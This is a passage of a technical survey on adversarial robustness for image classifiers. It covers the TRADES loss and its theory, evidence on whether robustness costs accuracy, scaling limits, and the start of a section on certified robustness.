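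where E is the average over inputs and X′ ranges over everything within ε of X. The proof has four steps:

1. Use the identity to write the left side as the excess natural error plus the boundary error.
2. Replace the excess natural error by ψ⁻¹(excess loss), which is at least as large by the result of Bartlett and colleagues.
3. Replace the boundary error by the probability that X lies within ε of the boundary, whether or not the classifier gets X right. This can only increase the total, and it removes the label Y from the term.
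4. An input lies within ε of the boundary when f(X) and f(X′) have different signs for some X′. Their product is then at most zero, where φ is at least 1, so the average of the largest φ is at least the probability from step 3.

The theorem requires only that φ(0) is at least 1. Step 4 also needs φ to be at least 1 for all negative inputs, which is true of all four losses in the table.

The number λ changes how closely the last term follows the boundary error. Suppose an input scores 1 and the attacker can lower the score only to 0.2, so the attacker fails. With the hinge loss, the term is 0.8 at λ = 1 and 0 at λ = 0.2. If the attacker can lower the score to −0.2, the attacker succeeds, and the term is 1.2 at λ = 1 and 2 at λ = 0.2. A small λ therefore brings the bound closer to the boundary error for safe inputs and further from it for vulnerable ones.

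The left side is the classifier's robust error minus the best natural error, R*, although the best robust error may be much higher than R*. In the striped example, R* is 0 but no classifier has a robust error below 0.5, so training cannot bring the bound below 0.5.

### What "tight" means

A second theorem shows that the bound is tight if the loss also falls to zero for large positive values, as all four losses do. For any amount by which robust error exceeds R*, there is a distribution, a classifier and a λ that bring the two sides arbitrarily close, so no smaller bound of this form holds in every case. The bound may still be far too high for any particular dataset and network.

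A simple case shows that the bound can be nearly tight. Suppose every input is positive with probability 0.8, and the classifier always answers "negative" with a score of −0.01. Its robust error is 0.8, which is 0.6 above R*. Its average hinge loss is 1.006, which is 0.606 above the minimum, and with λ = 0.0001 the last term is zero. The bound is therefore 0.606, compared with the true value of 0.6.

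The proof by Zhang and colleagues uses a classifier that labels every input "negative", although "positive" is always the better label. It has no decision boundary, so it has no boundary error. The proof therefore shows that the natural-error part of the bound can be exact, but not how closely the last term estimates boundary error.

The bound is loose in the striped example. The classifier that always predicts "positive", with a score of 1, has an average hinge loss of 1, and the last term is zero at λ = 1. The bound is therefore 1, the maximum possible error, while the robust error is 0.5.

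Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound on MNIST, with a network that distinguished ones from threes under a budget of 0.1. The two sides of the bound differed by 0.006 to 0.007 for four values of λ, which they call a very small gap. But the measured robust error was only 0.0057 to 0.0066, so the bound was about twice as large as the error it was meant to estimate.

### From the bound to the training loss

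Dropping the constants and ψ⁻¹ from the bound leaves an objective that a network can train on:

minimise E[ φ( f(X)Y ) + max over X′ of φ( f(X) f(X′) / λ ) ]

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs, and the second, the penalty, pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The stripes example shows how λ balances the two. With the hinge loss and scores of 1 and −1, the objective at λ = 1 is 2 for the Bayes classifier and 1 for the constant one, so minimizing it would select the constant classifier. At λ = 10 the values are 1.1 and 1.9, so minimizing it would select the Bayes classifier.

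Zhang and colleagues left out ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and relied on λ to make up for it roughly. For the hinge loss ψ⁻¹ has no effect, but for the logistic loss it makes a large difference. They also extended the objective to more than two classes:

minimise E[ L( f(X), Y ) + (1/λ) · max over X′ of L( f(X), f(X′) ) ]

Here f(X) is the network's list of class probabilities and L is a loss such as cross-entropy. λ has moved outside the loss, so 1/λ, which later papers call β, is now an ordinary weight. Zhang and colleagues call this step a heuristic, and their two theorems do not cover it.

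The version in common use, as *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, sets it out, measures the change in the prediction by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ pᵢ ln( pᵢ / qᵢ )

where p holds the probabilities for the original image and q those for the altered one. The divergence is zero when the two lists are identical. Cross-entropy between p and q equals this divergence plus a quantity that depends only on p, so both versions search for the same altered image.

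One training step of TRADES runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images and add a little Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001, to a copy of each.
2. Run PGD on the copy x′ to make the difference between f(x) and f(x′) as large as possible.
3. Add the ordinary loss on x to 1/λ times the difference between f(x) and f(x′), and average over the batch.
4. Move the weights a small distance against the gradient of that average.

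For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ten PGD steps of 0.007 with a budget of 0.031, marginally below 8/255.

The noise in the first item is necessary because the search cannot start at the original image. At x′ = x the two predictions are identical, so their difference is at its minimum, the gradient is zero and PGD would not move. A shift of 0.001 is only a quarter of a brightness step, but it moves x′ off the minimum. The gradient there may be tiny, but PGD uses only its sign and takes a full step. Mądry and colleagues' attack usually has a useful gradient even at the original image, because it compares the prediction with the label.

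### How the penalty differs from Mądry and colleagues' loss

Mądry and colleagues minimise the worst-case value of L(f(X′), Y), which compares the network's output on the altered image with the label. The TRADES penalty compares that output with the network's output on the original image.

Suppose a picture of a dog gets probabilities of 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for bird, and an altered version gets 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Mądry and colleagues' loss at the altered picture is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. The TRADES loss with a weight of 6 is 0.36 for the original picture plus 6 × 0.21 for the change in probabilities, or 1.61. Training with either loss pushes the network to resist this attack.

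The two losses differ when the network misclassifies the original input. Suppose it gives a dog picture a probability of 0.2 for dog and 0.7 for cat, and a small change to the picture raises dog to 0.6 and lowers cat to 0.3. An attacker maximizing Mądry and colleagues' loss would never choose this change, because it corrects the mistake. TRADES adds a penalty of 6 × 0.37 for it, because the prediction has moved. This follows from step 3 of the proof, which counts every input near the boundary, including misclassified ones.

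Zhang and colleagues point out that TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images, because the penalty does not use labels. Carmon and colleagues used unlabelled data to train the most robust CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests, with 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack.

An earlier method, adversarial logit pairing, also penalised differences between the predictions for the original and altered images. It found the altered image with an attack on the label and measured the difference by L2 distance. Zhang and colleagues object that L2 distance has no theoretical guarantee here, whereas TRADES uses a calibrated loss.

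### Results from 2019 and later attacks

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight while training ResNet-18, a standard medium-sized network, on CIFAR-10, and measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD. The last column is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Weight 1/λ | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
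| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

As the weight rose, each added point of robust accuracy meant a larger loss of natural accuracy. Going from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered natural accuracy by 4, but going from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowered natural accuracy by 5. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, natural accuracy fell by just a quarter of a point across the whole range of weights, probably because the task is easier. Zhang and colleagues say that the sweep verifies their theory of the trade-off. It shows how this loss behaves on these networks, and another method or more data might give a different curve.

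The main comparison used a larger network with the same design as Mądry and colleagues' wide one. With a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.92% natural accuracy and 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' method. With a weight of 1, it reached 88.64% and 49.14%, so at that weight TRADES did better on both measures.

A version of the method also won the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which drew 1,995 submissions. The images came from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The organisers ran the five best entries from the attack track against each network and scored it by the average size of the smallest L2 change that fooled it. The TRADES entry beat the runner-up by 11.41%. The attacks had access only to predicted labels, so the win is evidence of robustness to black-box attacks but not to white-box ones.

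Zhang and colleagues published the trained networks and kept a public list of attacks on them. The table combines entries for the CIFAR-10 network with results from Croce and Hein.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| DeepFool, minimising L2 distance | 81.55% |
| DeepFool, minimising L-infinity distance | 61.38% |
| FGSM | 61.06% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 55.28% |
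| AutoAttack | 53.08% |
| EWR-PGD (December 2020) | 52.92% |

DeepFool, an older attack that looks for a small successful change, was 20 points weaker when it measured the size of the change by the wrong norm. In the original evaluation, raising PGD from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points. AutoAttack's targeted loss found more successful attacks with 100 steps per wrong class, lowering accuracy to 53.10%.

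The estimate has hardly changed since then. The five strongest entries on the list, submitted between October 2019 and December 2020, left accuracy between 52.92% and 53.07%. The MNIST network's accuracy fell from 95.60% under 1,000 steps of PGD to 92.83% under AutoAttack and 92.46% under the best submitted attack. TRADES therefore lost about three points on each dataset but kept most of its claimed accuracy, unlike most of the defences re-tested in 2018 and 2020.

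Researchers still train with the TRADES loss. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) uses it with a weight of 5 to measure how robustness grows with data and network size. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) moves the KL term into the attack, so the attack maximises the sum of that term and the cross-entropy on the altered image.

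In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer, a newer type of network, with a TRADES weight of 3, mostly on images from an image generator. The table splits the robust error of three CIFAR-10 networks, measured with AutoAttack, into its two parts.

| Network | Natural error | Boundary error (at least) | Robust error (at least) |
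|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 12.86% | 43.10% | 55.96% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 15.08% | 31.84% | 46.92% |
| Wu and colleagues | 4.24% | 20.79% | 25.03% |

Between the first two networks, the boundary error fell by 11 points and the natural error rose by 2, which is the trade-off TRADES was designed to make. The third network has lower errors of both kinds, although it uses the same loss function as in 2019. Much of the gain comes from the extra data. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on the original CIFAR-10 images alone, it reached 77.16% natural accuracy and 56.85% under 40 steps of PGD. With 90% generated images, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%.

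With so much data, a higher weight no longer improved robustness. Raising it from 3 to 6 on the smaller transformer lowered natural accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 70.69%.

### Why the theorem gives no certificate

The theorem holds for every two-class classifier, but using it as a guarantee for a network trained with TRADES requires calculating its right-hand side, which contains the true maximum over all allowed changes. PGD can only underestimate this maximum, so a bound calculated with PGD can be lower than the robust error it is supposed to limit.

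Even an exact calculation would not certify individual images, because the theorem concerns averages over the whole distribution of inputs. Zhang and colleagues also left extending the theorem from that distribution to a finite test set for later work. The robust accuracy of a TRADES network is thus an empirical result, like that of Mądry and colleagues' networks. Zhang and colleagues' code page reports certified robustness of 62.6% at a budget of 2/255, but the proof comes from randomized smoothing, a separate technique that they combine with TRADES.

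### Runs that only look robust

The gap between PGD's value and the true maximum can become very large. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. Two of the runs gave these accuracies:

| Run | Natural | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
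|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A researcher who compared the two runs by natural accuracy and PGD would have chosen the unstable one, which is only half as robust as the other under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was far more effective than PGD on the unstable network, a known sign of gradient masking. That network's loss was also jagged around the images.

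Li and colleagues called a run unstable if accuracy under PGD exceeded accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight points. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten on CIFAR-100 with a learning rate of 0.1. (The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights.)

| Weight 1/λ | 128 images per batch | 256 images | 512 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
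| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Low weights, small batches and high learning rates all made the fault more likely. With a weight of 3 and 128 images per batch, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed it from all ten runs. The fault was also more likely on datasets with more classes. At a weight of 1, one run in six was unstable on CIFAR-10, compared with all ten on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues recommend weights from 1 to 10 on their code page, so users who follow this advice can run into the fault. Their own CIFAR-10 network used a weight of 6, and its AutoAttack result rules out a collapse of this size.

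Li and colleagues traced the instability to the KL penalty. During unstable epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the gradient of the penalty jumped while that of the ordinary loss stayed steady. In some epochs the network classified the altered training images more accurately than the originals, as FGSM-trained networks had done. It had apparently learned to make TRADES's search for altered images fail. That search looks for changes in the network's own prediction. When they replaced it with ordinary PGD on the label and kept the rest of the loss, the instability almost disappeared, and average natural accuracy was 50.26%, about three points below the regular runs.

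The TRADES penalty resembles logit pairing, which researchers had abandoned because it caused gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues had distinguished TRADES from logit pairing by its calibrated loss, but calibration cannot prevent gradient masking. It ensures that a low penalty implies a low boundary error only when the penalty is the true maximum. In an unstable run, the computed penalty is low because the search failed to find that maximum.

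Some unstable runs recovered without intervention. A difficult batch apparently caused a large update, natural accuracy dipped, and the jaggedness disappeared. Li and colleagues imitated this. After each epoch, they use the gradient at the point where PGD stopped to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget. If the estimate is too high, they discard that version of the network and add Gaussian noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch. On the seeds that had produced unstable runs, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, almost the same as in regular runs, while accuracy under PGD fell from 27.63% to 24.50%.

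## Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the natural accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by about eight points, and in the TRADES experiments natural accuracy fell further as the weight on robustness increased. Researchers disagree about the reason. The loss is unavoidable only if no classifier can be both accurate and robust on such data. If such a classifier does exist, the model may be too simple to represent it, the training set may be too small to identify it, or the training method may fail to find it.

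Accurate networks are not robust by default. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller changes to an image fooled the more accurate ones. According to the curve it fitted, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts the L-infinity change an attacker needs by about two thirds. But these classifiers were not trained to be robust, so the comparison cannot show how much accuracy, if any, a network has to give up to become robust.

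### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which the conflict is unavoidable. (Mądry was one of the co-authors.) The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- x₂ to x_d+1 each come from a Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

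With p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 54% of the time, but the average of all 900 has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/30, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features.

An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.2, can subtract 0.2y from every weak feature. Their average then has mean −0.1y, and its sign matches y only 0.13% of the time. The same budget can lower x₁ from 1 only to 0.8, so its sign doesn't change.

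Tsipras and colleagues proved that this conflict affects every classifier. If natural accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the budget is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% natural accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The proof compares two inputs that look alike. The first is a positive input with the correct first feature, x₁ = +1, whose weak features the attacker has shifted to centre on −η. The second is an unaltered negative input whose first feature happens to be wrong, so it also has x₁ = +1 and weak features centred on −η. No classifier can distinguish the two, so whichever label it gives them is wrong for one.

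Inputs with a wrong first feature make up 5% of the natural data, and inputs with a correct one make up 95% of the attacked data. A classifier with 99% natural accuracy misclassifies 1% of natural inputs. It is most robust when all these errors are on inputs with a wrong first feature, so that it misclassifies a fifth of them. It then correctly classifies a fifth of the corresponding attacked inputs, which is 19% of all attacked inputs.

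More data or a larger model cannot help, because the proof covers every possible classifier. But robustness in this problem requires giving up only about five points of natural accuracy, because the classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack. A second theorem, on linear classifiers, shows that ordinary training gives over 99% natural accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training produces the classifier that uses only x₁.

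Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour on real data. When they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, ordinary training used even pixels that were barely correlated with the label, and adversarial training ignored them. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels gave a classifier that was more robust than the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy fell as the training budget grew:

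| Training budget (L-infinity) | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.20% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

The theorem would predict such a decline, but so would a shortage of data or a poor training method.

### How far apart the classes are

In the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, as in the striped example, an allowed change can turn an input into one that plausibly belongs to the other class. This cannot happen if inputs of different classes are always more than 2ε apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured this separation in four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They found the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label, and recorded the smallest of these distances.

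| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget. The MNIST distances exceed 0.6, so the result also holds for the budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used. Yang and colleagues had to exclude a few faulty images, such as duplicates with conflicting labels. In SVHN, they excluded three of 73,257 images.

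They then proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are this far apart. The classifier finds the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and outputs the closest class. A cat picture from CIFAR-10 is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 0.212 from every other class. A change of 0.031 can alter each distance by at most 0.031, so the altered picture is within 0.031 of the cats and at least 0.181 from every other class, and the classifier still labels it "cat".

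This classifier requires every image that belongs to each class. If it has only a sample of the cat images, a new cat image is not at distance 0 from them and may be closer to a dog image. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their measurements cover particular datasets and cannot prove that the underlying classes are far apart. They argue that close pairs of images from different classes must at least be rare, since almost none appear in the data.

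The distances are weaker evidence than they seem. An L-infinity distance is the largest difference in any single pixel value, and almost any two different photographs differ by 0.212 or more in at least one of their 3,072 values. The distances therefore rule out one kind of conflict between accuracy and robustness on these images, but they do not show that a robust classifier is easy to learn.

In the same paper's training experiments, a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was 99.84% accurate on its training images and 93.45% accurate on them under ten steps of PGD. On test images, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. The network was accurate and robust on the images it had seen, but mainly failed to generalise to new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

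Yang and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With a TRADES weight of 6, dropout raised accuracy under PGD from 48.58% to 52.32% and left natural accuracy almost unchanged. With plain PGD training, it raised natural accuracy by 1.7 points and slightly lowered robust accuracy.

Tianyu Pang and colleagues answered differently in 2022 by redefining robust error. The usual definition keeps the original label for an altered image, even if the change has made the image typical of another class. Theirs compares the classifier's prediction with the correct label for the altered image. Under their definition, the Bayes classifier in the striped example makes no errors, with or without an attack. But training data contain no labels for altered images, so a training method has to approximate them from the labels of the originals.

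### Simple models, too little data and imperfect training

Preetum Nakkiran argued in 2019 that the trade-off can come from models that are too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, restate the result. On a particular problem, every linear classifier satisfies

robust error + (natural error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive γ. A linear classifier with almost no natural error must then have a robust error close to 1. Nakkiran's conclusion was that robustness conflicts with simplicity, and that a more complex model could avoid the loss.

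Mądry and colleagues found that wider networks recovered much of the natural accuracy lost to PGD training, which partly supports the idea that limited network capacity causes the loss. However, large networks can memorise even randomly labelled images, so Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, doubt that limited capacity explains the loss in practice and attribute it to limited data instead.

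Their explanation starts from linear regression, where the model predicts a number from several inputs. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x₁ + 0x₂ + 3x₃ and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with y = 3. Many rules fit this example, and training picks the one with the smallest weights, (0, 0, 3). If we add a second correctly labelled example, (1, 1, 0) with y = 2, the smallest weights that fit both are (1, 1, 3).

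The first weight has moved towards its true value of 2, but the second was correct at 0 and is now wrong. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with mean zero and variances 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 4 to 11, so adding correct data has made the model worse. Altered images can have the same effect in adversarial training, because they fix some aspects of the model while the data leave others undetermined. The effect disappears with enough data to determine every weight.

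Raghunathan and colleagues therefore recommend robust self-training, which uses unlabelled images to supply the missing information:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Run adversarial training on both collections.

For linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, they proved that this removes the trade-off. The natural error is no higher than that of the ordinary model, and the robust error equals the natural error. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images and a budget of 8/255, it reduced the trade-off but did not remove it:

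| Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

An ordinary network that also used the unlabelled images reached 96.4%, still 4.6 points above the best robust network. Training for robustness to rotations and shifts, however, did not reduce natural accuracy. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised natural accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%.

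If limited data is the cause, the loss of accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10, where the gap in natural accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed with more labelled images. But Tsipras and colleagues had found, most clearly on MNIST, that adversarial training improved natural accuracy when images were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful.

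Neither experiment could use more images than the original datasets contained, but image generators can now supply more. Generated images raised both the natural and the robust accuracy of Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer by about 17 points. Much of the accuracy lost to robust training on CIFAR-10 was therefore due to a shortage of data.

The training method can also lower accuracy without adding much robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied CIFAR-10 training images that an attacker can push over the decision boundary with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Varying the size of the perturbations applied to these images during adversarial training changed natural accuracy but barely affected robust accuracy. Weakening the perturbations applied to the other images greatly reduced robustness.

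Full-strength changes to images near the decision boundary seem to reduce accuracy with little benefit. Wang and colleagues think these changes complicate the boundary without teaching the network a pattern that holds for new images. Their method makes smaller changes to these images, and they report that it balances accuracy and robustness better than 14 related methods. Earlier researchers disagreed about these images, and some gave them more weight instead of less.

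### Two theorems from 2026

Morris and colleagues asked how much accuracy a robust classifier has to give up when its shape is completely unrestricted. They compare two regions of the input space. A₀ is the region that the Bayes classifier labels positive, and A_ε is the same region for a classifier with the lowest possible robust error at budget ε. Within any bounded part of the space, the Hausdorff distance between them is the furthest one may have to travel from a point in either region to reach the other. The theorem says that this distance is

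- at most C√ε if the boundary of A₀ may have corners (technically, if it is locally Lipschitz)
- at most Cε if the boundary is smooth.

The constant C depends on the data and the norm but not on ε. The theorem covers two-class problems with continuous densities. The combined density of the two classes must be positive everywhere, and near the boundary the gap between their densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from it. The theorem does not cover Tsipras and colleagues' problem, whose first feature takes only two values and therefore has no density, so the two results are compatible.

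The theorem limits how far the decision boundary moves, but a small movement can still cause many errors. In the striped example, the classifier that always predicts "positive" is within ε of the Bayes classifier by this measure, yet its natural accuracy is 50%, compared with 100% for the Bayes classifier. This example also violates the continuity condition.

The limit is also too weak to restrict much for images at the usual budgets. An earlier bound shrank with ε only as ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that factor is 0.999. The new exponents do not depend on d, but in the smooth case the constant C grows in proportion to d. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, and multiplying it by 8/255 gives about 96. Since no two images are more than 1 apart in the L-infinity norm, the limit rules nothing out unless the rest of the constant is below about 0.01. A version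 for finite data needs at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples, or around 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ for CIFAR-10.

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) proved that in another setting robustness still reduces accuracy even with unlimited data. The model is a simplified transformer that reads labelled examples of a new task in its input, then classifies an unlabelled example without changing its weights. In every task the two classes are Gaussian, with opposite means μ and −μ and the same covariance, and tasks differ by a random rotation. The attacker has an L2 budget smaller than the length of μ.

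Whether robustness reduces accuracy depends on r, the number of distinct variances among the directions that help separate the classes. The theorem requires at least r layers, a suitable loss such as logistic loss, and training that finds the true minimum. Under these conditions, adversarial training loses no natural accuracy if r is 1, but loses a fixed amount if r is 2 or more, even with infinitely many tasks and examples.

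A case with two features shows why. The best ordinary classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. The best robust classifier divides the mean by the variance plus a number τ, which grows with the budget. Suppose both means are 1 and the variances are 1 and 0.25. The ordinary weights are 1 and 4, so the classifier relies mainly on the less variable feature. With a budget of 0.94, τ is 1 and the weights become 0.5 and 0.8.

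| Classifier | Natural error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary | 1.3% | 31.0% |
| Best robust | 2.1% | 26.1% |

If the variances were equal, both sets of weights would point in the same direction and the two classifiers would make the same predictions. When the variances differ, a larger model or dataset cannot remove the loss of accuracy, because each classifier is already the best possible for its purpose. The existence proof by Yang and colleagues does not apply here because Gaussian classes always overlap.

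Kumano also trained standard six-layer transformers on two-class tasks with real images. On Caltech-256, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered natural accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and natural accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. The theorem does not cover these images, so the drops in natural accuracy could have any of the causes discussed above.

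### Current scores and the limits of scaling

Robust networks now lose little natural accuracy on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues' 2025 vision transformer had 95.76% natural accuracy, slightly more than the ordinary network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017. The best ordinary networks are close to 100%, about four points higher than the transformer.

Robust accuracy is much further from 100% than natural accuracy, and it has risen slowly since 2024. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reported 74% under AutoAttack in April 2024, three points above the previous best. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% in 2025, and the most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 list has 75.28%, with 93.6% natural accuracy. All the robust accuracy figures are for an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

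The 2024 scaling study tried to predict how far the existing approach could go. It trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted the formula

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where L is the TRADES loss on test images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

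Even with perfect generated images, the fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. The study's best network used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Reaching the plateau would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024, by the study's estimate. These estimates extrapolate to a billion times more computation from one family of networks and one training method, so the exact figures are very uncertain. The slow progress since 2024 is at least consistent with the prediction.

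Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for the remaining gap. They consider all the inputs to which a network assigns a given class with more than 90% probability. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill, using the participation ratio:

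(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Here λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along their D principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and D if it is spread evenly over all of them. Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class fill about 10 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to that class fill about 3,060. A set with that many dimensions lies close to almost every image, so an attacker can move almost any image into it with a small perturbation.

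Across 18 networks, the set of inputs a network classified confidently had fewer dimensions when the network was more robust, but even the best network's set had far more dimensions than real photographs do. The sampling method may account for part of this pattern. If a tiny change to the starting noise is enough to make a network confident, the sample is still almost pure noise, which fills every dimension. A robust network needs larger changes, which remove more of the noise. The number of dimensions may therefore partly measure vulnerability rather than explain it.

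### How people do on the same images

People may do no better than the predicted plateau of 90%, which would make it less of a failure. In a small evaluation for the scaling study, people labelled images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the study's best network. The study estimated that human accuracy on these images is also about 90%, because roughly one in ten no longer fits its original label. In one image labelled as a horse, for example, people no longer saw a horse. This supports Fort's objection that the usual budget is too large for some CIFAR-10 pictures.

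How often adversarial examples fool people depends on which network the attacker targets. Earlier experiments that the study cites found that examples made against robust networks fool people more often than those made against ordinary ones. An attack on a robust network has to change features that people also use.

If the estimate is right, it weakens the argument from class separation. Yang and colleagues measured distances between existing photographs, but an altered picture can look like another class without being close to any photograph in the dataset. A classifier could still score above 90% by giving such pictures their original labels. This need not reduce its natural accuracy, since these pictures don't occur in ordinary data, but its labels would differ from what people see.

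## Randomized smoothing and certified robustness

An attack searches for one harmful change, so a better attack may find one that earlier attacks missed. A certificate relies on a property of the classifier that limits the effect of every allowed change, so it also covers future attacks. For example, no allowed change can shift the score of the linear classifier worked by hand by more than ε Σ|wᵢ|. For deep networks, researchers have obtained certificates by tracking the whole set of allowed images through the layers, averaging the network's answers over random noise, or building networks whose scores change only slowly as the input changes.

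### Bounds computed layer by layer

Interval bound propagation starts from the lowest and highest value that each pixel may take. It then computes lower and upper bounds for every unit, layer by layer, up to the logits. If the lower bound on the correct class's logit is above the upper bound on every other class's logit, the image has a certificate.

Interval arithmetic often gives bounds that are much too wide because it ignores how the values of different units depend on each other. Suppose a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units both copy its value, and the output is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The true output is always 0.1, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.1 to 0.3. Because this range includes negative values, the method can't certify that the output stays positive. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

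In 2018 Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, and separately Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues, published tighter bounds based on convex relaxation. Convex relaxation replaces the hard problem of finding the worst allowed change with an easier one that also includes some cases the network could never produce. Wong and Kolter, for instance, replaced the bent line that describes a ReLU unit with a triangle around it. The worst case over the larger set is at least as bad as the real one, so a network that passes the easier test on an image is certainly robust on that image, though one that fails may still be robust.

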